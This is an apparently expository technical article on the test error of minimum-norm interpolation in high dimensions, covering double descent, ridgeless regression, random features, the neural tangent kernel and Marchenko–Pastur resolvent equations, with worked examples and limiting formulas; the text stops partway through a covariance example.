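# Test error of minimum-norm interpolation in high dimensions, and Adlam and Pennington's analysis of the neural tangent kernel

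## Minimum-norm fits, kernels and the proportional limit

Minimum-norm interpolation fits a model with more adjustable coefficients than there are data points. Such a model can usually match its training data exactly in infinitely many ways, and the method picks the match whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Around 2016, experiments with neural networks cast doubt on the general view, long held by statisticians, that fitting noisy data exactly is a mistake. Theorists have since used random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, to work out how well exact fits predict new data. For several models, they have derived explicit formulas for the prediction error that are exact in the limit where data and model are both large. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, derived one of the more intricate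 of these formulas, for a simplified version of a two-layer neural network. Under this formula, the error can rise and fall again at model sizes far beyond what an exact fit needs.

In regression, we are given n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each input xᵢ is a list of d numbers and each label yᵢ is a number, and we want a function f that predicts the labels of new inputs. Training error is the average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² over the n pairs. Test error is the expected value of (y − f(x))² on a new pair from the same source. If the labels contain random noise, no f can bring the test error below the variance of that noise. Many authors therefore subtract this variance and report only the excess. An interpolator is a function with zero training error.

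The standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warned that a model with zero training error will typically predict poorly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that this view was still widely accepted. The experiment that did most to unsettle it came from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. With every explicit safeguard against overfitting switched off, it classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they retrained the network on random labels, it still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

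The network, its size and the training algorithm were the same in both runs, so any guarantee that depends only on which labelings the network can fit must be the same for both. No guarantee is possible for the second run, where the labels were random, so this kind of guarantee can't cover the first run either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same argument in reverse. If the set of functions the network can effectively reach were simple, its training and test errors would have to be close, and training error on random labels would have been high, which it was not.

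Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the difficulty already arises in linear regression when d is at least n, so it has little to do with neural networks. The linear case is simple enough to work out algebraically.

### The smallest exact fit

A linear model predicts with f(x) = ⟨b, x⟩, the inner product of the input x with a coefficient vector b. With the n training inputs as the rows of an n × d matrix X and their labels in a vector y, an exact fit is a solution of Xb = y. When d exceeds n and the rows of X are linearly independent, there are infinitely many solutions.

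The smallest case has one data point and two coefficients. Let x = (1, 2) and y = 5, so an exact fit requires b₁ + 2b₂ = 5. The vectors (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all satisfy this equation, and every solution has the form (1, 2) + c(2, −1) for some number c. Because (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, the squared length of a solution is 5 + 5c². This is smallest when c = 0, so the minimum-norm solution is (1, 2).

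There are three ways to arrive at the same vector in general. One is a formula:

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy

Here ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix and leaves the zero ones at zero. When the rows of X are linearly independent, the formula simplifies to Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. In the example, this is (5/5)·(1, 2). When n exceeds d and the columns are linearly independent, the formula gives ordinary least squares, so the same definition covers both models that are too small to interpolate and models that are large enough.

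The second route is ridge regression, which minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² with penalty λ > 0. (Some authors divide the first term by n, which only rescales λ.) Its solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. In the example this is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), which approaches (1, 2) as λ goes to 0. This is why the minimum-norm fit is also commonly called the ridgeless solution.

The third route is gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind nearly all neural network training. On the squared error it repeats the update

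b ← b + tXᵀ(y − Xb)

with a small step size t. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a short proof that, started from b = 0, it ends at β̂. (The Hastie is the same as the textbook's.) A step size of at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX guarantees convergence to some least-squares solution. Each update adds Xᵀ times a vector, which is a combination of the rows of X. Starting from zero, b therefore never leaves the row space, the set of all such combinations, and neither does its limit.

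The row space of X contains only one solution. If it contained two, their difference would also lie in the row space, and X times that difference would be zero, making it perpendicular to every row. Only the zero vector is both in the row space and perpendicular to every row, so the two solutions must be equal. The minimum-norm solution lies in the row space because any component perpendicular to the rows adds length without changing the fit.

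In the example with t = 0.1, gradient descent visits 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 times (1, 2), and so on, converging to (1, 2). The update rule has no term for the norm. The bias towards a small norm, usually called implicit regularisation, comes from starting at zero. If gradient descent starts at (3, 0), the same update rule leads to (3.4, 0.8), the solution closest to (3, 0). The starting point therefore matters for neural networks, whose weights start at random values.

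How far off is such a fit? Suppose the labels follow yᵢ = ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ + εᵢ, with noise εᵢ of mean zero and variance σ². Hold the inputs fixed and average over the noise alone. The excess test error then splits into a squared bias, the error of the average fit, and a variance, the scatter of the fits around their average. For test inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and unit variance, the formulas of Hastie and colleagues reduce to

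bias = ‖Πβ‖², variance = σ² Tr (XᵀX)⁺

where Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to all the rows of X, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues.

If the true coefficients in the example are (3, 1), the fit without noise is (1, 2). It misses the component (2, −1), so the bias is 5. A noise term ε in the label moves the fit by ε/5 times (1, 2), which contributes a variance of σ²/5. The bias therefore comes from directions in which the data contain no information, and the variance from the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX. A single nonzero eigenvalue close to zero is enough to make the variance very large. Random matrix theory is useful here because it describes how the eigenvalues of a large random XᵀX are distributed. Other authors also average over the inputs or over a network's random weights, which changes the split between bias and variance.

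### Kernels and random features

The prediction of the minimum-norm fit at a new input x is xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The inputs appear in it only through inner products with one another. One can therefore replace each input by a longer list of features g(x), possibly infinitely long, and never write the list down, provided one can compute K(x, x′) = ⟨g(x), g(x′)⟩. This function K is a kernel, and the resulting predictor is

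f̂(x) = K(x, X)(K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹y

where K(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs and K(x, X) is the row of values between x and each of them. As λ goes to 0 this becomes the interpolator whose coefficients on the features have the smallest norm.

Zhang and colleagues solved this system with no penalty on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding a ridge penalty did not improve it. They also found that the norm alone does not explain test error. Preprocessing the images with wavelets lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A small norm can be a good reason to prefer one exact fit to another on the same features, but it is a poor guide to which features to use.

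A random features model is a kernel method of finite size. Draw N weight vectors wᵢ with independent standard Gaussian entries, choose a nonlinear function σ such as max(z, 0), called the activation, and predict with

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩/√d)

This is a neural network with one hidden layer of width N in which the first layer stays at its random starting values and only the output weights aᵢ are fitted. Its kernel is an average over the N hidden units:

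K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩/√d) σ(⟨wᵢ, x′⟩/√d)

By the law of large numbers, K_N approaches a fixed kernel as N grows. At finite N it is random, and its n × n matrix has rank at most N, so a model with fewer than n hidden units cannot fit arbitrary labels. The practical advantage of this model is that N can vary without changing the data, whereas in plain linear regression, changing the number of coefficients means changing the inputs.

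Belkin and colleagues varied N in this way on 10,000 MNIST digits, with complex exponentials in place of σ and the minimum-norm solution wherever an exact fit was possible. As N grew, the test error first traced a U shape, then peaked at N = n = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell below the minimum of the U. The limiting kernel with infinitely many features did better than any finite N. They named the pattern double descent, and *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits them with the term. They cite earlier observations of it in neural networks, going back to Bös and Opper in 1997. Spigler and colleagues had also already compared the transition to jamming, the point at which a packing of particles becomes rigid.

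They explain the second descent by the norm of the fit. With more features, more exact fits are possible, so the smallest norm among them falls. In the two-coefficient example, adding a third input coordinate equal to 1 lowers the smallest possible squared norm from 5 to 25/6. In a demonstration with ten data points on a line, the norm (in comparable units) fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

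This is plausible, but their theorem is rather limited and covers only noiseless labels. It bounds the error by a multiple of exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) times a sum of norms, where B is a constant. The bound is strong when d is 1 or 2. When d is comparable to n, (n/log n)^(1/d) tends to 1 and the exponential factor stops shrinking as n grows, so high dimensions need a different kind of calculation.

### The neural tangent kernel

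Real networks train the first layer too. Write f(x; θ) for the output of the two-layer network above with all its weights collected in θ. There are P = N(d + 1) of them: N output weights and Nd first-layer weights. For a small change b away from the starting weights θ₀,

f(x; θ₀ + b) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), b⟩

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is still nonlinear in x but linear in b. Fitting b is therefore linear regression on P features, the entries of the gradient, and the corresponding kernel is

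K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced and named this function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The derivative with respect to an output weight aᵢ is σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩/√d)/√N, so the random features kernel is one of the NTK's two parts. The other comes from the first-layer weights.

The earlier result about gradient descent now applies. On the linearised network, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to θ₀, which is the fit with the smallest change b. Writing f₀ for the network's output before training, the trained network predicts

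f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

This is kernel regression on the labels after subtracting f₀. The random function f₀ only adds variance, and Adlam and Pennington describe two ways to remove it, a step they call centring. One can subtract the initial output throughout, or train the scaled difference of two networks that start out identical.

Jacot and colleagues proved that when the width goes to infinity with the data held fixed, the NTK converges to a fixed function and stays there during training. When N is only comparable to n, the kernel is still random at initialisation, which makes the problem both interesting and hard. The linear approximation may also fail by the end of training, so Adlam and Pennington define their predictor by the kernel formula. Whether a trained network stays near its linearisation is a separate question.

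### Why everything goes to infinity together

At any finite size, the test error of these models depends on the particular random inputs and weights, and exact expressions for it are complicated. Taking a limit simplifies them. Classical statistics fixes the number of coefficients, d, and lets n grow. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, summarizes the classical result for maximum likelihood in this limit: under regularity conditions, the estimate converges to the truth, and its error has a known bell-shaped distribution. This limit is unsuitable here because n eventually exceeds d by any factor, so both exact fits to noisy labels and the peak in test error at the threshold disappear.

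The alternative is the proportional limit, in which n, d and, for networks, N all go to infinity with their ratios held fixed. A simple example is the average of n Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, where each coordinate has variance 1. The expected squared distance between this average and the true mean is d/n. As n grows, this goes to zero if d is fixed, but it stays at 1 if d/n is held at 1, because each new observation adds another coordinate of the mean to estimate. *Regularized Variational and Spectral Log-Density-Ratio Estimation in the Gaussian Location Model* (2026) uses this limit, where the squared length of a sample mean tends to that of the true mean plus d/n.

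*Sampling Distributions of Optimal Portfolio Weights and Characteristics* (2019) contrasts the two limits and notes that the sample covariance matrix converges to the true one when d is fixed. When d/n is fixed instead, the sample eigenvalues stay spread out, and the variance formula above depends on them.

The error stays above zero in this limit, but its random fluctuations vanish. In the averaging example, the squared distance has standard deviation √(2d)/n, so it is 1 ± 0.14 when d = n = 100 and 1 ± 0.014 when d = n = 10,000. The spread shrinks because the squared distance is a sum of many small independent contributions whose fluctuations cancel. Something similar holds for ridge regression, though it is much harder to prove. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) states a theorem under which, for large enough n, bias and variance lie within relative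 errors of n^(−0.49) and n^(−0.99), respectively, of deterministic formulas, except with probability n^(−10). For n = 10,000 the first of these errors is about one per cent. The ridgeless case needs an extra argument and may have larger errors. In practice, a limiting formula describes both a single large training run and the average over many.

*Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) traces the proportional limit, which predates its use in neural network theory, to calculations by Andrei Kolmogorov in 1967 and lectures by Peter Huber in 1972. It also describes a first course on linear models in which the instructor recommended more than ten observations per coefficient. Following that rule keeps a regression well away from the interpolation threshold.

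The ratios φ = d/n (input dimension per sample) and ψ = d/N (input dimension per hidden unit) fix the proportions of the two-layer network, including its width per sample, N/n = φ/ψ. Linear regression has no hidden layer, so only φ matters, which is then the number of features per sample. Its interpolation threshold is at φ = 1. In the random features model, the threshold is at N = n, or φ = ψ.

The full network's parameter count, P = N(d + 1), is a product of two quantities that both grow with n, and to leading order P/n² = φ²/ψ. For example, if n = 1,000, d = 2,000 and N = 500, then φ = 2, ψ = 4 and the width per sample is one half. The random features model has 500 fitted weights and cannot interpolate 1,000 arbitrary labels. The same network with both layers trained has 1,000,500 weights, which is about n², or 1,000 per sample. By parameter count alone, even a single hidden unit, with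 its 2,001 weights, would pass the threshold P = n.

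## Ridgeless linear regression with uncorrelated inputs

The test error of a minimum-norm fit has a simple formula when the d input coordinates are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. As before, the labels are yᵢ = ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ + εᵢ, with noise of variance σ². The variance of ⟨β, x⟩ is r² = ‖β‖², so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is r²/σ². Predicting zero for every input requires no data and has an excess test error of r², so a fit with a larger excess error is useless.

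Suppose first that the coordinates are Gaussian. We can then compute the exact average of each part of the excess error, the bias ‖Πβ‖² and the variance σ² Tr (XᵀX)⁺, for every finite n and d.

### Bias

When d is at most n, the rows of X span the whole space, so Π is zero and there is no bias. When d exceeds n, they span only an n-dimensional subspace, and the fit misses the part of β outside it.

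Hastie and colleagues find the average size of the missing part with a rotation argument. Rotating a Gaussian vector with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance leaves its distribution unchanged. The span of the data therefore has no preferred direction, and the average of ‖Πβ‖² depends only on the length of β. We may replace β by r times any one of the d coordinate vectors, and averaging over all of them gives r²/d times the trace of Π. The trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto, here d − n, so

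average bias = r²(d − n)/d = r²(1 − 1/φ)

With twice as many features as samples, the fit misses half of the signal, and with ten times as many, it misses 90%. These shares vary little between large data sets. A bound in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) implies that for n = 10,000, the recovered share of ‖β‖² is within 10% of n/d with probability above 99.95%.

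### Variance

Take d > n and consider the noise εᵢ in a single label. To fit it, the prediction at xᵢ has to move by εᵢ while the predictions at the other n − 1 training inputs stay where they are. The coefficients must therefore move perpendicular to those other inputs. If Dᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the span of the others, the shortest move that works has length |εᵢ|/Dᵢ. The full effect of the noise is the sum of these n moves. Since the noise terms are independent, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

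variance = σ² Σᵢ 1/Dᵢ²

The sum equals Tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹, an identity that Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, use to study rare large errors.

For Gaussian inputs we can average each term. The other n − 1 inputs leave d − n + 1 dimensions perpendicular to them, so Dᵢ² is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) when k is at least 3, and an infinite mean when k is 1 or 2. Adding n terms gives n/(d − n − 1). When d < n, the same argument works with the d columns of X in place of its n rows. The average variance is therefore

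- σ² d/(n − d − 1) for d ≤ n − 2,
- infinite for d = n − 1, n or n + 1,
- σ² n/(d − n − 1) for d ≥ n + 2.

Belkin and colleagues derive the formula for d > n from the inverse-Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ for Gaussian X. They credit the case d ≤ n to Breiman and Freedman (1983).

The distances Dᵢ also explain why the error diverges at d = n. When d = 2n, the span of the other inputs leaves out about n dimensions, so Dᵢ² is about n and the sum of the n terms 1/Dᵢ² is about 1. When d = n, the span leaves out only one dimension. Dᵢ² is then typically of order 1, however long the input is, and the sum is at least of order n. Fitting even small errors in the labels therefore requires large changes in the coefficients. Adding features beyond d = n increases the distances, so smaller changes are enough to fit the noise and the variance falls.

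*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the spike to the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, which approach zero near φ = 1. For large n, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √φ)² to (1 + √φ)². This interval runs from 1 to 9 at φ = 4, but from 0 to 4 at φ = 1.

The average error can be infinite even when every single fit has finite error. Zhu and Lu show that, for fixed n and d, the probability that the error exceeds the bias by more than x shrinks like x to the power −(|d − n| + 1)/2. Their error is averaged over the noise, so this probability is over the random draw of inputs. The result agrees with the exact formula, in which the mean is finite only when d and n differ by at least 2. When they differ by 2 or 3, the mean is finite but the variance across data sets is infinite, so simulated averages close to the peak are unreliable.

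No other exact fit can avoid this variance, because every interpolator satisfies X(β̂ − β) = ε, which determines the part of its error inside the span of the data. Zhu and Lu conclude that no exact fit has an average excess error below σ² Σᵢ 1/Dᵢ². The minimum-norm rule only avoids adding more error. The variance falls beyond the threshold because the extra features let the model fit the noise with smaller coefficients.

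### The limiting curve

Letting n and d grow with φ = d/n fixed turns the exact averages into

excess test error → σ²φ/(1 − φ) for φ < 1

excess test error → r²(1 − 1/φ) + σ²/(φ − 1) for φ > 1

Hastie and colleagues prove this limit without assuming Gaussian inputs. Independent coordinates with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four are enough. They also give the limit of the fit's squared norm, which is r² + σ²φ/(1 − φ) below the threshold and r²/φ + σ²/(φ − 1) above it. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1 the formulas give:

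| φ | Bias | Variance | Excess test error | Squared norm of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.33 | 4.08 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of 5 here. Least squares does better up to φ = 0.83, and the interpolator does better only above φ = 1.25. The interpolator's error has a local minimum of about 3.47 near φ = 1.81, then rises back towards 5 as the bias comes to dominate.

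The interpolator has lower error than the zero predictor when σ²/(φ − 1) < r²/φ, that is, when φ(SNR − 1) > SNR. If the SNR is 1 or less, no φ satisfies this, and the error falls steadily beyond the interpolation threshold but approaches r² from above. If the SNR is above 1, the two predictors break even at φ = SNR/(SNR − 1), and the error has a local minimum of 2rσ − σ² at φ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1).

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, every regression with fewer than 0.78 features per sample has a lower error than the best interpolator, which is the one at this local minimum. The error goes to zero as φ does, so the global minimum always lies below φ = 1, and there is no advantage in going past the peak, even though the error descends again there.

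The norm column shows that the norm of the fit falls everywhere above φ = 1, as it must if the shrinking norm explains the second descent. But between φ = 1.81 and φ = 10, the norm falls from 4.00 to 0.61 while the test error rises from 3.47 to 4.61, because the fit is shrinking towards zero and losing signal faster than noise.

Hastie and colleagues compared the limit with simulations at n = 200, using Gaussian inputs and values of r² from 1 to 5, and the simulated errors follow the limiting curves. This n is large enough because, away from the peak, the exact variance is already close to its limit. With 362 features (φ = 1.81) and σ² = 1, the exact variance is 200/161, or 1.242, and the limit is 1.235. The agreement is worse near the peak. With 210 features, the exact variance is 22.2 and the limit is 20.

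### Badly wrong labels

In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) simulated training sets with gross errors. In the main experiments, n was 50, d went up to 5,000, and only 20 features affected the labels. Werner added 100 to a tenth, a quarter or half of the training labels, tested on clean data, and averaged over 500 runs. The test error rose as d increased to n and fell afterwards. At d = 5,000, it was comparable to the error after training on clean labels, and the minimum-norm fit did better than several methods designed to resist outliers.

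Werner calls this robustness surprising, but the isotropic formula predicts most of it and makes it look less useful. At n = 50 and d = 5,000, the fit keeps only 1% of the signal. In the runs with standard Gaussian coefficients, r² averages 20, so the bias is about 19.8, almost the error of predicting zero. Adding 100 to five of the 50 labels contributes about 690 to the expected error at d = 20 but only about 10 at d = 5,000, because there the fit hardly responds to any label. Even so, with these outliers the fit at d = 5,000 has a larger expected error than predicting zero.

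### When new features carry missing signal

The low error at small φ depends on a generous assumption, namely that even the smallest model observes every relevant feature. Hastie and colleagues relax this by letting the labels depend on further features that the model does not see. These are independent of the observed ones. Suppose the observed features carry a share κ of the total signal r². The remaining (1 − κ)r² then acts as additional label noise during training, and it also adds an error on new data that no linear fit to the observed features can remove. The limit becomes

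(1 − κ)r² + [σ² + (1 − κ)r²] φ/(1 − φ) for φ < 1

(1 − κ)r² + κr²(1 − 1/φ) + [σ² + (1 − κ)r²]/(φ − 1) for φ > 1

The shape of the curve now depends on how κ grows with φ. Their example is 1 − κ = (1 + φ)^(−a), where a larger a means the first features carry more of the signal. With a = 1.5, and still with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the error dips to 4.93 near φ = 0.1, diverges at φ = 1, falls to 4.33 near φ = 3.5 and then rises slowly towards 5. This is a double descent with its lowest point above the threshold, although the gain over predicting zero is small. With a = 5, the lowest point is back below the threshold, at about 2.2 near φ = 0.4, and the best interpolator has an error of about 3.5. When the SNR exceeds 1, any a up to 1 + 1/SNR puts the minimum above φ = 1.

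Belkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion at finite n. Their example has 100 features with ‖β‖² = 1, 40 samples and noise of variance 1/25, and the model uses a random subset of the features. The test error, including label noise, is 1.04 with no features, grows without bound as the subset size approaches 40, and falls to 0.67 with all 100. With random subsets, using every feature beats any model below the interpolation threshold whenever the SNR exceeds D/(D − n − 1), where D is the total number of features. The example meets this condition, since its SNR is 25 and the bound is 1.69.

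Test error depends strongly on the order in which features enter the model. If the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and the features with the largest coefficients enter first, the same formula gives a minimum of about 0.12 with 14 features, compared with 0.67 for all 100. Belkin and colleagues call this selection "prescient" because it requires knowing in advance which features matter. They argue that interpolation suits problems with many weak features and no good way to choose among them, and that careful selection can do better in scientific settings where people understand the features.

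The result does not depend on Gaussian features either. Belkin and colleagues also studied a noiseless Fourier model, in which the data are n randomly chosen values of a signal with D frequencies, and the fit uses a random subset of p frequencies. In *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) added noise and the case p < n. For a signal of total energy 1 and noise of total energy σ², their limiting error with all D frequencies is 1 + (σ² − 1)n/D. This is lower than the error from predicting zero only if the SNR exceeds 1, as in the Gaussian model.

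### Model size and data dimension

An omitted-feature model may not represent a large neural network well. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, regard the misspecification as ad hoc because, without it, the test error of uncorrelated linear regression is lowest below the interpolation threshold. Correlated inputs can also move the minimum if β aligns with the directions of largest variance. Mei and Montanari also note that some ridge penalty always improves on the ridgeless fit in this simple model.

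Their more basic objection is that linear regression ties the number of coefficients to the dimension of the data, a point *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) also makes. Each new coefficient therefore adds an unknown to the problem. These added unknowns increase the bias above φ = 1, because the same n samples cover a smaller share of a larger space.

Changing n while d stays at 1,000 also moves the error along the curve. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, 553 samples give φ = 1.81 and an error of about 3.47, while 900 samples give φ = 1.11 and an error of about 9.5. The extra 347 samples nearly triple the error, although the model and the task are the same. Because d and n enter the formula only through the ratio d/n, the effect of a larger model can't be separated from that of a smaller sample or a higher-dimensional problem using the formula alone.

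## Random-matrix equations for correlated inputs

Real inputs rarely vary equally in every direction. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph are correlated, for example, so a few combinations of pixels account for most of the variance. Let C be the d × d covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_d are the variances of the inputs along the corresponding eigenvectors. As in the general model of Hastie and colleagues, we assume that each input is x = C^(1/2)z, where the coordinates of z are independent with mean zero and variance 1.

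The excess test error of a fit β̂ is now (β̂ − β)ᵀC(β̂ − β). The rotation argument from the isotropic case no longer applies, because the error depends on whether β points along directions of high or low variance. We instead use an equation for the average behaviour of a random matrix inverse.

In this section, ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖², so λ is the earlier penalty divided by n. With the sample covariance Ĉ = XᵀX/n, the solution is (Ĉ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n.

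### The resolvent and the Marchenko–Pastur law

The matrix R = (Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of Ĉ. It has the same eigenvectors as Ĉ, with eigenvalue 1/(ŝ + λ) in place of each eigenvalue ŝ. The average of these new eigenvalues, m = Tr R/d, is the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalue distribution of Ĉ at −λ. The values of m for all λ determine this distribution, so it suffices to find an equation for m.

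We get one by leaving out a single sample. Let R₋ᵢ be the resolvent computed without xᵢ. The standard formula for changing a matrix by one rank-one term gives

R xᵢ = R₋ᵢxᵢ / (1 + xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n)

The vector xᵢ is independent of R₋ᵢ. In high dimensions, xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n is a sum of many small contributions, so it is close to its mean, Tr(CR₋ᵢ)/n. Dropping one sample hardly changes this trace, so the denominator is close to 1 + δ for every i, where δ = Tr(CR)/n.

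Now write out the identity R(Ĉ + λI) = I sample by sample:

I = λR + (1/n) Σᵢ R xᵢxᵢᵀ ≈ λR + (1/n) Σᵢ R₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ / (1 + δ)

On average xᵢxᵢᵀ equals C, and R₋ᵢ is nearly R, so I ≈ λR + RC/(1 + δ). Solving for R gives

λR ≈ κ(C + κI)⁻¹, where κ = λ(1 + δ)

The approximation holds for traces and for products with fixed vectors, and the test error depends only on these quantities. The two matrices still have different eigenvalues.

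For isotropic inputs, C = I and δ = φm, and the result is a quadratic equation for m:

m = 1 / (λ + 1/(1 + φm))

Its solution contains a square root. If we continue the solution to negative λ, the root becomes imaginary exactly when −λ lies between a = (1 − √φ)² and b = (1 + √φ)², the interval that the nonzero eigenvalues fill. The imaginary part divided by π is the density of the eigenvalues,

√((b − s)(s − a)) / (2πφs) for a < s < b

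When φ exceeds 1, the remaining fraction 1 − 1/φ of the eigenvalues is zero. This eigenvalue distribution is the Marchenko–Pastur law. Adlam and Pennington's calculation for the NTK also uses resolvents, but of larger block matrices.

### The effective ridge

The resolvent equation has a direct meaning for regression. Averaged over the noise, the ridge fit is (I − λR)β, which is close to C(C + κI)⁻¹β. This is what ridge regression would give if it knew the true covariance and used the penalty κ instead of λ. We call κ the effective ridge. Substituting the formula for R into the definition of δ gives an equation for it:

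λ = κ(1 − (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ))

Each term sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) is the fraction of the signal along eigenvector j that remains after shrinkage. The fraction is near 1 when the variance sⱼ is far above κ and near 0 when sⱼ is far below κ. The sum is therefore the effective number of directions that the fit learns.

As λ goes to 0, κ also goes to 0 if d is less than n, because the sum can never reach n. If d exceeds n, a κ near zero would make the sum larger than n and the right-hand side negative, so κ approaches the positive value at which the sum equals n. The minimum-norm fit then effectively learns n directions from n labels, and the positive penalty κ determines how they are spread over the spectrum.

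For isotropic inputs with φ > 1, the ridgeless value of the effective ridge is κ = φ − 1. The fit keeps a fraction 1/(1 + κ) = 1/φ of the coefficients on average, matching the result of the rotation argument. With an explicit penalty of λ = 0.01, the effective ridge is about 0.02 at φ = 0.5, 0.10 at φ = 1 and 1.02 at φ = 2.

Minimum-norm interpolation can act like ridge regression even when no penalty is imposed. A theorem by Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, gives the simplest explanation. We can append q columns of random numbers, with mean zero and variance t/q, to any data matrix X. The minimum-norm fit depends on the inputs through XXᵀ, and the new columns add a random n × n matrix to it. As q grows, this matrix converges to t times the identity by the law of large numbers, so the minimum-norm fit on the widened data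 converges to ridge regression on the original data with penalty t (in the undivided convention). The many low-variance directions of a real data set and the nonlinear part of a random feature can have the same effect as the random columns.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derive the effective ridge differently, by treating the sample covariance as the true covariance multiplied by a random noise matrix. They handle this product with the S-transform, a function from free probability, which is a theory of large random matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated. Replacing Ĉ with C multiplies λ by the S-transform of the noise, which here is the factor κ/λ. This approach has the advantage of extending easily to models with several sources of multiplicative noise, such as finite data and a finite number of random features,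 because each source contributes its own factor.

The earlier results covered only squared errors. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, proved that the whole distribution of the minimum-norm coefficients matches that of a ridge estimator in a simpler problem, where one observes C^(1/2)β directly with added Gaussian noise and uses the effective ridge κ as the penalty. The match holds for any function of the coefficients that changes no faster than they do, uniformly over penalties down to λ = 0, and doesn't require Gaussian inputs.

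### Test error for a general covariance

Two distributions summarise the problem. H is the distribution of the eigenvalues of C. G is the same distribution with each eigenvalue weighted by the share of ‖β‖² along its eigenvector. For φ > 1, Hastie and colleagues first solve

1 − 1/φ = ∫ dH(s)/(1 + c₀φs)

for the positive number c₀. This is the ridgeless equation for the effective ridge in another form, with κ = 1/(c₀φ). The limits are then

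bias = (1 + V)‖β‖² ∫ s/(1 + c₀φs)² dG(s)

variance = σ²V

V = c₀φ ∫ s²/(1 + c₀φs)² dH(s) / ∫ s/(1 + c₀φs)² dH(s)

As printed, their general variance formula lacks the factor c₀, which their later formula for two eigenvalues includes. For isotropic inputs, c₀φ = 1/(φ − 1), and the formulas reduce to the isotropic limits given earlier.

The expression becomes easier to read if we put the noise back in. Let M be the bias without its factor 1 + V, which is the signal variance that shrinkage by κ removes. Let u = (1/n) Σⱼ (sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ))², which equals V/(1 + V). The total test error E, including label noise, then satisfies

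E = M + σ² + uE

The last term is the error from fitting noise, and its noise level is E rather than σ². The part of the signal that the fit misses acts like noise in the training labels, and so does the error that comes from fitting it. This feedback makes E diverge as u approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that the inputs have finite moments, that the eigenvalues of the covariance C are bounded above and away from zero, and that φ stays away from 1. Hastie and colleagues bound the difference between the formula and the actual error by a constant times n^(−1/7), although they expect the true rate to be about n^(−1/2). Below the threshold, the excess error is σ²φ/(1 − φ) for every C.

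A small example shows how much the direction of β matters above the threshold. Let φ = 2, and let half the eigenvalues be 4 and half 1/4. The equation for κ becomes κ² = 4 × 1/4, so κ = 1. The fit keeps 80% of the coefficients in the high-variance half and 20% in the low-variance half. This gives u = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and V = 2.125. With a signal variance βᵀCβ of 5 and σ² = 1, the results are:

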